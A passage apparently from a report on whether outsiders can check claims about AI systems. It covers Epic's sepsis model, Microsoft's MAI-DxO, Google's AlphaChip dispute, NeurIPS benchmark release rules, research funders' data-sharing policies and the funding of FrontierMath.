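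There was no public test for Epic's sepsis model, but any hospital that used it had the model's scores and its patients' outcomes in its records. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the two and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they used for alerts, the model missed about two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, as customers are supposed to do.

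Michigan was not the only place where the model did poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, so in at least one of them the model did slightly worse than guessing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also describes the independent results as poor.

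The Michigan study counts against the strong version of the claim that outsiders need public benchmarks. The researchers examined a commercial product thoroughly using private records and found a fault that mattered to patients. Real records were probably better than a public set would have been, because they showed how the model performed where doctors were using it.

Public data would have helped explain why the results ranged so widely. Hospitals treat different patients and define sepsis differently. Some researchers calculate the AUC from the highest score each patient received during a stay, while others count every prediction separately. With gated access to a shared set of records that included the model's scores, researchers could have applied one definition and one method and seen how much of the variation disappeared.

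A shared test would be less useful for the second version, released in November 2022, because Epic trains it on each hospital's own data. A score from one hospital's model is therefore weak evidence of how another hospital's will perform. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This was a large improvement, but results still varied between systems, and most alerts were likely to be false.

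A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other patients will raise 40 true alerts and 190 false ones. Only 17% of its alerts will be correct.

The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Hospitals with research staff can do this. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), for example, tested Epic's model in two county emergency departments. A small hospital without a statistician has the records but may have nobody to analyse them.

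### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced both a medical AI system, MAI-DxO, and the benchmark on which the company tested it. The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO directs existing language models through these steps, and the paper reports that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Compared with the same kind of models working alone, it was also more accurate and cut estimated medical costs by more than half.

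It is unclear whether outsiders can get what they need to rerun the study. Subscribers can read the original cases in the journal, so another group could build a similar test. To repeat Microsoft's test, they would also need its step-by-step versions of the cases, its rules for answering questions the published cases do not cover, and its standard for accepting a diagnosis. They would also need MAI-DxO or enough detail to rebuild it. Rebuilding it may be feasible, since the paper reports that the method raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

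Published cases also create a risk of contamination, because the journal prints the diagnosis with each case and a language model may have been trained on it. An outside group could largely avoid this by testing the system only on cases published after the underlying model's training ended. Until then, the comparison with physicians relies on Microsoft's own work.

### Google's chip placement method

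A chip contains large ready-made blocks, such as memories, which engineers call macros. Their placement affects the chip's speed and power use. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Google researchers, described an AI system that learns to place macros by trial and error. Their 2021 paper in *Nature* claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on every key measure.

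The system, later named AlphaChip, places one macro at a time on a grid. It then receives a score based on a quick estimate of quality:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Lower is better. Engineers only learn the true speed and power of a design after much slower software has placed and wired everything else.

The *Nature* paper promised the code on reasonable request. Google put much of it online in January 2022, but two important parts, including the calculation of the proxy cost, came only as a compiled program that outsiders could run but not read. Google has released one test design, an open-source processor called Ariane, and has kept the blocks from its own AI chips private. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reports that neither the code nor the data was fully available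 in November 2025.

Cheng and colleagues reconstructed the hidden parts and published their own versions. They also created nine test cases by combining three public chip designs with three manufacturing technologies. They compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial program from the software company Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that tries random changes to a layout and accepts harmful ones less often as it runs.

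Google researchers rejected the first round of this work, published in 2023. According to Cheng and colleagues, they objected that the critics had not pre-trained the system on other chips, had used too little computing power, may have stopped training too early, and had relied on older manufacturing technologies. Google published an addendum to its *Nature* paper and, in August 2024, released a version of AlphaChip that it had pre-trained on 20 blocks from its own chips.

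The critics then repeated the tests with Google's pre-trained version, twice the recommended number of training rounds, more computers and a 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing still had a better proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip had better timing in five, according to the paper's table, although the text gives six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. Cadence's program had the shortest wiring in eight of the nine.

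AlphaChip was also much more expensive to run. On one of the larger designs, it took 64 hours on a cluster that would cost about $33 an hour to rent, or roughly $2,100 in total. Simulated annealing took 11 hours on one machine, for about $36.

The critics also checked whether the score that the system learns from, called the proxy cost, predicts the quality of the finished chip. They compared the two across 30 layouts with low (good) proxy costs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing and area. Among good layouts, then, the score is a poor predictor of how fast the chip will be.

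Cheng and Kahng have a stake in the dispute because they helped to write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google reported beating. This matters less than it would in a private study, because they have published their designs, code and results, so anyone, including Google, can check whether they treated AlphaChip unfairly. On Google's Ariane design, their AlphaChip runs scored 0.761 and 0.772, where lower is better. These are slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's public records, which suggests that they trained AlphaChip properly. Simulated annealing scored better than both runs, at 0.750.

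### What licences and secret designs leave open

Not everyone can check the final speed and power figures, though, because they come from Cadence's commercial software. Cadence allowed the researchers to publish the scripts that control it, but only people with a licence can run them. For one of the three manufacturing technologies, the researchers also had to protect the chip manufacturer's secrets, so they reported wirelength and power only relative to AlphaChip's result and left out the target clock speed.

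Google's Ariane file lacks the timing and layout information that the commercial software needs, so outsiders can use it to compare wirelength and proxy cost but not speed, power or area. They therefore cannot use the only design Google released to test the main claim in *Nature*.

The effect of pre-training is also uncertain. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained the system on variants of Ariane, it had a worse proxy cost than Google's pre-trained version in all three technologies. The 20 blocks Google used for pre-training may have been better training material, but nobody outside the company can vary them to find out.

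The public evidence makes it unlikely that AlphaChip is generally better than older methods, but it does not show how the system performed on Google's own chips in 2021, when the company compared it with its own engineers. Other researchers have continued to build on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but says that it learns inefficiently. As its title suggests, the paper describes matching human experts as a goal the field has yet to reach.

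### How the cases compare

| Case | Test data the outsiders used | What they lacked | Where the dispute stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools | Questions they wrote or adapted | The company's questions and grades | Near-zero hallucination disproved for 2024; 90% unchecked |
| Paxton AI | Public Stanford data and Paxton's results | Little | Both scores explained |
| Epic, first version | One hospital's private records | Shared records from many hospitals | Fault found; wide range of results unexplained |
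| MAI-DxO | None so far | Possibly the converted cases and the system | No outside test |
| AlphaChip | Public chip designs | Google's chip blocks and some of its code | Advantage not reproduced; results on Google's chips unchecked |

Whether outsiders could test a claim with their own data depended largely on how broad it was. They could challenge general claims, such as "hallucination-free" or "superior or comparable" to humans, with any fair set of questions or designs. But only the company's own data can confirm or refute a narrower claim, such as that a tool scored 90% on that company's questions or beat particular engineers on particular chips. A company under criticism can therefore replace a broad claim with a narrow one that nobody else can check, even if it doesn't intend to avoid scrutiny.

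Access to the product mattered at least as much as access to test data. The Stanford researchers had their questions ready but could not test AI-Assisted Research until Thomson Reuters allowed it. The Michigan researchers needed no permission because their hospital was already a customer. In chip design, Google released a working version of its system, and outsiders could make progress with public designs even though the original designs stayed secret.

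The outsiders also needed specialists who could spend months on the work. Lawyers had to read the cases behind hundreds of answers, and Cheng and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of a program they could not read. Public data lets the next group start from the results, though it does not replace that labour. Other researchers can use the Stanford grades and the chip designs, but anyone who doubts the Michigan figures would need another hospital's records.

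## How do conferences and journals make researchers release their benchmarks?

Google's *Nature* paper on chip placement promised the code on reasonable request, but outsiders had to wait until January 2022 for most of it. A conference or journal can prevent such delays by refusing to publish a paper until the data and code are available. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has detailed rules of this kind for benchmarks in its Evaluations and Datasets Track.

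### A submission under the 2026 rules

Suppose a university team spent $225,000 writing the 500 legal questions in the earlier illustration and wanted to publish them at NeurIPS in 2026. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers required the team to submit the paper, data and code by May 6.

The team would first put the questions on a website that will keep them available for years. NeurIPS's 2026 hosting guidelines recommend Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. Authors can use their own site instead, but then have to prepare the dataset's description themselves.

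This description must be in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, web address and licence, lists its files, and specifies the type of data in each column. For the legal benchmark, it might record that one column holds the question text and another the maximum number of points. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) shows that software can use such a file to load a dataset without special code and to detect removed files or renamed columns.

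Since 2026, authors have also had to fill in eight "responsible AI" fields. The right-hand column shows what the legal team might write.

| Field | What authors must state | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data and uses to avoid | Covers the law of one state in 2026 |
| Biases | Groups or situations that the data over- or under-represents | Few questions about rural tenants |
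| Personal information | Sensitive details, such as health or age | Invented clients only |
| Use cases | What the data measures, with evidence that it does | Written advice, not courtroom work |
| Social impact | Likely benefits and harms, including misuse | A high score could lead people to skip a lawyer |
| Synthetic data | Whether there is any | No |
| Source datasets | Any datasets this one comes from | None |
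| Provenance | How people or software collected, labelled and cleaned the data | One lawyer wrote each question and another checked it |

The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), write in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that one reason for the new fields is to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. The field on use cases is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it covers much of what Truong and colleagues call a benchmark's design. The owner of a private benchmark could fill in all eight fields without revealing any of its questions.

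The team then submits a link to the data along with the Croissant file. Reviewers must be able to open the data "without a personal request to the PI", the principal investigator who leads the project. This prevents the researchers from choosing who sees the data and lets reviewers open it without revealing their names.

Software checks whether the link works and the fields are present, and reviewers receive a report. According to NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines, the organisers desk-rejected (turned down without a full review) submissions that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. Authors can correct small faults during the review, but empty or placeholder text in the file may also lead to desk rejection. Software can detect an empty field but not a false answer, so reviewers still have to judge what the authors wrote.

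A team does not have to make its questions public when it submits them. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle can create private links for reviewers. NeurIPS announced its decisions on September 24. Teams with accepted papers had to make their data and code public by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version of the paper is due. If a team does not release a dataset by then, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. It may also remove a paper if the team changes the data so much that the reviews no longer apply.

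### What authors may keep back

NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ allows authors to keep a held-out set private, for example to avoid contamination. The paper must describe the held-out set, and its main contribution must be the part of the dataset that the authors release.

NeurIPS doesn't set a minimum percentage of a benchmark that must be public. If the legal team released 400 questions and kept 100 private, it would probably meet the conditions and could reuse $45,000 worth of questions. ProfBench, which is half public, would be a harder case. The Remote Labor Index would probably fail as a dataset submission, since its makers released only 10 of its 240 projects.

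NeurIPS also allows gated access, but only when restricting access serves the public good, as with sensitive medical data. Access must go through an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, provides quick responses, and is guaranteed to be maintained for many years.

NeurIPS gives PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, as a good example of gated access. Anyone can apply after learning how to handle data about human subjects and agreeing to the rules. Authors may not use gating for other purposes, such as keeping data behind a data transfer agreement, and NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper that misuses the exception. The exception would not cover a company that wanted to approve only friendly researchers, or a hospital that took six months to answer each request.

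Even with gated access, medical researchers could not always use the recommended websites, which generate a Croissant file describing a dataset only after someone uploads the data. Privacy law or a data use agreement may forbid that upload. Al Attrach and colleagues built a program that creates the file on the hospital's own computers. It took less than 33 seconds to describe MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records with 886 million rows, and it produced valid files for 24 of 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025. The program makes it easier to meet the rule on descriptions, but outsiders still need access to the records to test anything.

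Confidential legal documents could in principle qualify for gated access too, but NeurIPS gives only medical data as an example. Lawyers would need a procedure for granting access that is as open and lasting as PhysioNet's, and even then attorney-client privilege could prevent them from sharing client files.

The hosting rules do not apply to papers that introduce no new data, such as an audit of an existing public benchmark. They also do not apply to pure evaluation environments, such as a simulated website, where an AI system carries out tasks in software. If such an environment is the paper's main contribution, the authors must release the code when they submit the paper.

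The call for papers applies this requirement to benchmark suites, evaluation environments, data generators and software tools. The instructions to reviewers are less strict about code, which is "strongly encouraged" for papers on benchmark design, and they let reviewers accept a software tool without code if the authors have a convincing reason. Researchers can therefore justify withholding code more easily than withholding a new dataset.

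### How the rules became stricter

NeurIPS founded its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and asked for access to data from the start. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for detecting unexpected objects in images, reprints the questionnaire that authors had to answer. All authors had to link to their data, and benchmark authors had to make all the necessary datasets, code and evaluation procedures accessible. But authors could choose any host and offer the data through an interface they controlled, provided they ensured access and maintenance.

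*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) lists some of the later changes. NeurIPS began requiring an explicit data licence in 2022 and disclosure of any use of large language models in 2023. In 2024 it encouraged authors to provide Croissant files, but many found this burdensome because the software was at an early stage, according to Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*. By 2025 the main hosting sites could generate the files automatically, and NeurIPS required both the files and long-term hosting.

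NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* (2025) warned authors that an invalid file or inaccessible data could lead to desk rejection, and it required public release by the camera-ready deadline. The 2026 rules on responsible AI fields added to these requirements.

The track's growth helps explain why NeurIPS wanted automatic checks. Submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Checking every link and licence by hand would take time that reviewers could spend on the benchmarks' questions.

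The track was called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026. When NeurIPS (2026) announced the new name, it argued that scientific disagreements often come from differences in how researchers design and report evaluations. The track now explicitly invites papers that audit, reproduce or criticise earlier evaluations, and it does not require papers to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. Guha and colleagues say that academics get little credit for retesting systems on an existing benchmark, and this policy could help.

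The broader scope also led NeurIPS to loosen its rule on code. In 2025 it required authors to submit benchmark code, but in 2026 the requirement depends on the type of paper. An analysis or theoretical paper can omit code if it gives reviewers enough detail to judge its claims.

### Other conferences and journals

Some venues require less. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* reports that, as of 2025, LREC, a conference on language resources, did not require structured documentation or standard metadata. The paper also describes a checklist on which authors state whether their datasets are public, though they can apparently complete it even if the answer is no.

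Data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets, might seem likely to have better documentation than an AI conference. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared a sample of their papers with 232 from the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023. These are the shares of papers that covered each topic:

| Topic | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
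|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns | 12% | 58% |
| Context of the speech, for language datasets | 17% | 72% |

The NeurIPS papers did much better, even before the responsible AI fields existed. Some of the difference is probably due to subject matter, because a dataset about soil or stars raises fewer social concerns than one about people. The comparison is also about documentation, so it does not show which venue's data was easier to obtain.

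Medical journals may publish evaluations that rely on data outsiders cannot see. For example, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the Michigan study that tested Epic's sepsis model on one hospital's private records. If the researchers had submitted those records to NeurIPS as a new dataset, they would have had to release them or set up suitable gated access. That requirement could have delayed the study or prevented its publication, and hospitals would have had less warning that the model missed most patients with sepsis.

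The *JAMA Internal Medicine* and *Nature* papers are only two cases, and they do not show what either journal requires today. But the Michigan study is a good reason not to apply NeurIPS's rules everywhere, because a strict release rule can keep a useful evaluation from being published, even though it helps outsiders check the ones that are.

### How far authors comply

In its own review of the 2025 track, NeurIPS found that over 80% of accepted papers used one of the four recommended hosting sites. Another 13% used their own site or a custom arrangement. Most included the required Croissant metadata, but 11.9% of initial submissions had no licence information, 4.9% had no description and 3.5% had no web address. Without licence information, an outsider may be able to download a benchmark but not know whether they are allowed to reuse it.

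Few authors filled in the responsible AI fields in 2025, when they were still optional. Yet most NeurIPS papers in the earlier comparison discussed the limits of their data in the text. This suggests that many authors were willing to describe these limits but did not also put them in a form that software can search.

Al Attrach and colleagues retrieved a Croissant file for 426 of the 497 accepted papers from 2025, or 86%. The other 71 did not necessarily break the rules, since papers without new data did not need a file. NeurIPS reports that 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets, so few papers may have lacked a required file. However, a Croissant file only describes a dataset. It does not prove that the dataset is complete or that the link will still work in five years.

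The requirements do not seem to have been hard to meet. Of the 851 authors who answered a NeurIPS survey, 82% said that hosting went smoothly, and 63% thought the rules improved quality. Most complaints were about very large datasets, limits set by the hosting sites and technical trouble near the deadline. Al Attrach and colleagues cite an estimate that writing a Croissant file takes only 15 to 30 minutes, even by hand. By comparison, writing the 500 legal questions would take 1,500 hours.

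A release rule lets reviewers inspect a benchmark before publication, but it doesn't ensure that they do. In a survey answered by only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 77% said that the datasets were easy to access. About 10% had difficulty, most often because of very large files or missing or broken links. Another 11% judged the paper by its text alone. The share of all reviewers who never looked at the data may be higher, because those who answered the survey were probably among the more conscientious.

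These figures are also weak evidence that benchmarks remain available. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of data for one area of software development, excluded papers whose datasets were unavailable. Some authors had withheld their data for reasons such as industrial confidentiality. In other cases the links were missing or broken, or the authors had not explained how to get the data.

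The survey included 45 papers, which used 62 public datasets. Half of the datasets from before 2020 were on project websites or older repositories, while those released since 2022 are increasingly on shared sites such as GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face. A project website can easily disappear when its funding ends or a student leaves, and NeurIPS's hosting rule addresses this problem. It is too early to know how many of the benchmarks from 2025 will stay available.

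### Academics must publish their tests, and companies need not

Guha and colleagues object that release rules disadvantage academics. Publication guidelines typically require academics to make their benchmarks fully accessible online, where developers can train on them. A company can keep its test private, announce a score on its website and reuse the questions for its next model.

NeurIPS lets authors keep a held-out set or use gated access, so "fully accessible" overstates what it requires. But the held-out set cannot be the main contribution. The legal team would therefore have to publish most of its $225,000 worth of questions, and it might also have to meet a funder's conditions.

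The rules apply equally to papers from companies and universities. A company's researchers have to release their data if they submit a new dataset to NeurIPS, and academics can avoid the rules by posting a paper online without submitting it anywhere. In practice the rules still affect academics more, because they need publications to get jobs and grants, while a company can sell a model without submitting a paper.

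Companies also produce many of the benchmarks they cite. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in companies' announcements in 2025, 36 were made wholly or partly by a developer that used them to test its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created. More than half of the 36 were new in 2025. Of the people listed as authors on all the highlighted benchmarks published that year, 49% worked in industry and 33% in academia.

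It is unclear how many of the 231 benchmarks were never peer reviewed, because Baack and colleagues recorded each benchmark's paper, its date and its authors' employers, but not whether a conference or journal had accepted the paper. Counting the 36 in-house benchmarks doesn't answer the question, since some of them may have passed peer review and some academic benchmarks may have appeared only as preprints. AIME 2025, the benchmark that companies highlighted most often, comes from a mathematics competition for American school students.

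Companies also have a practical reason not to wait for peer review. Baack and colleagues note that leading AI conferences usually take five to six months from the submission deadline to publication. A company that wants to show how its new model performs on a new kind of task may release several models in that time.

Requiring peer review would not necessarily give the public better tests. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined 445 benchmarks that had passed peer review at leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations.

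Releasing a benchmark's questions can expose faults that reviewers miss, but companies may ignore the findings. Baack and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in company announcements that year came after this finding.

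### Ways to reduce the imbalance

*LLM Olympiad* proposes keeping a test sealed until the evaluation and then releasing everything. NeurIPS's timetable already allows something close to this. In 2026, decisions were announced 20 weeks after the submission deadline, and authors could keep their data behind a private link until then. The legal team could have used this time to test every available system on questions that were not yet public.

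The team would still get only one round of testing before release. A permanent held-out set would last longer, but the paper argues that if part of a benchmark is public, developers may still tune their models too closely to its task.

Another approach puts more of the duty on developers. The position paper *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* argues that developers who report a score on a public test should also publish their training data or statistics on how much of the test that data contains. Only 9 of the 30 models it examined met this standard. Four had openly licensed training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and statistics. The researchers obtained new information about three more models by contacting the developers.

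Academics could then keep publishing their tests, and readers would know which scores to treat with caution. But unless the training data is public, outsiders have to trust the developer's figures.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes that regulators also ask for some of the information that NeurIPS asks of authors when companies use benchmark scores to show that they comply with the law. Companies would have to disclose the origin, authors, age and difficulty of the items, whether anyone has tested for contamination, and how much the experts who wrote the hardest items were paid. Rivals and academics could use this information to challenge a weak test even if the questions stayed private. The proposal would not cover scores that companies use only in advertising.

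Some public bodies are more willing than NeurIPS to let evaluators keep questions secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, lists test sets at risk of contamination among the things evaluators may need to withhold. An evaluator following that guidance could keep all 500 legal questions private and publish only the results, while the university team would have to release most of them to publish the benchmark at NeurIPS.

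## What do research funders require, and what do they get?

Funders can set conditions before researchers start writing a benchmark, whereas conferences see it only after it is built. Funders usually require researchers to submit a data plan, release the data by a certain date, justify exceptions and report on progress. Researchers who break these conditions may lose the rest of the grant or find it harder to get another.

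### A grant from application to default

Since April 27, 2026, applicants to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have had to fill in a web form about their data. A team seeking the $225,000 needed to write the 500 legal questions, for example, would have to complete it. According to the University of Central Florida (UCF), the form covers access limits, public archiving and the date of public release, and applicants can't submit a proposal without it unless they give a justification. Reviewers judge the data plan as part of the proposal.

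NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) sets the main rule, which applies to grants awarded since January 22, 2026. Researchers must share all the data behind a publication when the publication appears, and must describe and justify any exceptions in the plan. If the legal team wanted to keep 100 questions private, it would have to justify this before writing any of them.

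During the grant, the team would report its papers and datasets to NSF. It can no longer type a dataset into a progress report, because the report takes its entries from NSF's public repository. The terms of every NSF grant apply the agency's public access rules, under which researchers should release the data behind their papers as their plan describes. A team that kept its questions secret without permission would therefore probably be breaking the terms of its grant, although NSF's notice does not specify a penalty.

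The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most publicly funded medical research in the country, is more specific about penalties. Its policy (NIH, 2020), which took effect in January 2023, allows it to add conditions to a grant or end it if researchers ignore their plan. After the grant ends, NIH can count the failure against the researchers' institution the next time it applies for funding. This gives the institution a reason to follow up with researchers who have lost interest in an old dataset.

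### Does a benchmark count as data?

None of the main rules was written for AI benchmarks, so researchers must work out how the general definitions apply. NIH's policy defines scientific data as recorded factual material good enough "to validate and replicate research findings", whether or not it supports a publication. If a paper reports that a chatbot answered 70% of medical questions correctly, nobody can replicate that figure without the questions and the answer key, so the policy almost certainly covers both. It probably also covers the chatbot's answer to each question, because a reader would need those answers to check the grading, though evaluators routinely discard such item-level results.

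The scoring code is a less clear case because a program is not obviously factual material. NIH also exempts grants for infrastructure development, and a team paid only to build a shared benchmark could try to argue that it is infrastructure. The argument would be weaker if the team also published results.

NSF's rule is broader. According to a summary by MBLWHOI Library (2026), a research library in Massachusetts, researchers should publicly share software and other project outputs as well as data. This would include a scoring program. NSF links to separate guidance for several fields, including engineering and the geosciences, but not for computing, so most AI researchers have only the general rules to follow.

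The data rules of Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, cover all digital research data that a project generates, including test questions. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model contract for its grants, requires researchers to put the data in a trusted repository and make it "as open as possible as closed as necessary". They must also give information about any tools that others need to reuse or validate the data. The contract sets no common release date, and each project writes its own deadlines into its data plan.

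In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds much of the academic work on computing. EPSRC's *Policy framework on research data* says that publicly funded data should generally be as widely and freely available as possible. The University of Cambridge's *What does EPSRC want me to do with my research data?* says that data behind a paper must be online no later than the paper, and that data researchers do not intend to publish must be online within a year. EPSRC lets universities meet its expectations in their own ways, so the consequences of not complying are harder to predict than at NIH.

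In October 2026, UKRI, which oversees Britain's research councils, published a single policy for all of them. It will apply to funding opportunities that open from April 1, 2027. The consultation draft (UKRI, 2025) covered algorithms, software and code, and had a section on failure to comply.

| Funder | Questions and answer key | Scoring code | Latest release date | If researchers default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
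| NIH | Almost certainly covered | Unclear | Publication or end of grant, whichever is first | Extra conditions, loss of the grant, harder future funding |
| NSF | Covered | Covered | Publication, for data behind a paper | Probably a breach of the grant's terms |
| Horizon Europe | Covered | Information about it required | Set in each project's plan | Possible cut to the grant |
| EPSRC | Probably covered | Unclear | Publication, or one year if unpublished | Less clear |

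The Horizon Europe entry on cuts comes from the European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2024), which explains when the Commission can reject costs or reduce a grant.

### Room for a held-out set

The funders seem to have written their exceptions with patient data and patents in mind, but several could also cover a held-out test set. NSF lists the validity of results among the grounds for withholding data, and a benchmark's results lose validity once models have trained on its questions. EPSRC's principle that inappropriate release should not damage the research process could support the same argument.

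NIH would require the researchers to have a legal, ethical or technical reason for withholding data. Contamination might count as a technical reason, but a cautious team would ask NIH first. Many people who commented on NIH's draft policy asked it to make data sharing the default, which NIH considered but decided against. It expects researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing" of their data, and its staff decide what is appropriate for each project.

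Horizon Europe has the widest exception. Researchers can withhold data if releasing it would harm their legitimate interests, including commercial ones, as long as they justify this in their data management plan. A start-up with a European grant could therefore keep a benchmark of legal tasks private and charge companies to use it. It would still have to describe the dataset publicly and list its authors and licensing terms, so outsiders would know that the benchmark exists and whom to ask about it.

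The Commission is stricter about licences. If a project releases its data, it must use a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution, or one at least as permissive. A team probably couldn't add a clause forbidding AI developers to train on its questions, because the licence would no longer give users equivalent rights. The team would have to either keep some questions private or let everyone use them for any purpose.

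### Simpler forms and looser control

NIH (2026) replaced most of the text in data-sharing plans with yes-or-no questions, starting with applications due on May 25, 2026. Its staff had assessed over 1,100 plans since 2023 and found that most were acceptable, at least after small revisions, but that many were too long. Researchers now answer whether they will share as much data as is appropriate, whether they will share it on time, and whether it will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires. Anyone who answers no has up to 300 words to give a specific reason.

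Short answers should make it easier to spot a project that intends to withhold its data. But NIH now has less control over later changes to a plan, because under its *Implementation Update* (2026) researchers no longer need approval before making them. Since October 1, they have reported changes, such as a new release date, in their regular progress reports. A team could decide on its own to hold back its medical questions for another year, and NIH might not find out until months later. NIH could still object then, and the policy's final deadline is still publication or the end of the grant.

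NSF kept more control. Its grantees need written approval from their programme officer for any change to the data plan that also changes the project's objectives or scope. But delaying a release by a few months might not count as such a change, so the difference between the two agencies may be small in practice.

### Do these rules increase sharing?

The largest body of evidence comes from Horizon 2020, the EU programme that ran before Horizon Europe. Its participants had to make their papers open, and many also had to share their data. *How open is EU-funded research data?*, on data.europa.eu, describes a study that collected 218,558 publications and 6,231 datasets from the programme. The study found that 83% of the publications complied with the open access policy.

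The results for data were much worse. According to EURIreland's *New report confirms positive momentum for EU open science* (2021), only about 39% of the deposited datasets were findable, meaning their description included a permanent identifier and a link to the file. For about 32%, the link led to a file the researchers could fetch. If that share applies to all 6,231 datasets, an outsider could have downloaded about 2,000 of them.

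The 32% figure probably understates how many of the datasets people could get. Patient records available through a proper application procedure would fail the test, and so might a dataset whose download button is one page further on. However, the figure covers only deposited datasets, so it leaves out projects that produced data and deposited nothing.

data.europa.eu also reports a compliance rate of 95%. The text presents this as a figure about publishers, but a footnote links it to Article 29.3 of the grant agreement, which was the article on research data, and to projects that had to follow it. If the footnote is right, nearly all of these projects met the data rule on paper while most of the deposited files were hard to reach. That is possible, because a project can write a plan and make a deposit without checking that the link works. EURIreland also mentions problems with the projects'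 own reports.

An older data-sharing requirement had similar results. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, a public council paid for hundreds of research projects and required the researchers to make their data available. Couture and colleagues (2018), in *A Funder-Imposed Data Publication Requirement Seldom Inspired Data Sharing*, tried to obtain the data from 315 of these projects and succeeded with 26%. In half of the failures, they had lost contact with the person who held the data. In another 35%, no contact information was available. One advantage of the newer policies is that they make researchers deposit data while they are still being paid, which would prevent many such losses.

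Neither study shows how much the rules increased sharing, because both measured sharing under a rule without a comparable group of projects that had none. Without the Alaskan rule, the sharing rate could have been 5% or 25%. A better test would compare NIH projects whose researchers applied shortly before January 25, 2023 with those whose researchers applied shortly after, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. This comparison will soon get harder, because NIH is moving its older grants onto the new plans during fiscal year 2027.

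These studies also cover science in general, and AI benchmarks may be released more reliably. A file of 500 questions is usually easier to host than an archive of ocean measurements, and benchmark authors want others to use their tests because that brings citations. Still, the studies are a good reason to check whether the files can be downloaded instead of counting how many researchers promised to release them.

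### Funders who order a benchmark

Some organisations pay for benchmarks directly, and what they want from a test affects how much of it becomes public. OpenAI paid for HealthBench and released it to the public. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They published most of the questions and kept a private set to detect models fitted too closely to the public ones.

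In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside groups to apply for funding to build new evaluations. It advised applicants to keep their tests out of models' training data where possible. A public funder would normally expect every question to be put on the open web, but an applicant who followed Anthropic's advice strictly could not do that.

In the US, NSF requires researchers to share the data behind their papers so that others can build on the research. NIST's new testing programme asks data providers for unpublished datasets because it needs questions that developers have not seen. A university team funded by NSF could therefore find that its grant conditions prevent it from supplying its questions to NIST, unless it had planned for a held-out set in its application.

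### FrontierMath

The funder of FrontierMath got access to questions that the public did not. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, introduced in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI kept nearly all of the problems private to prevent contamination.

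On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had set a record on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark by solving about 25% of the problems. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a note to its FrontierMath paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Until then, readers had not known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

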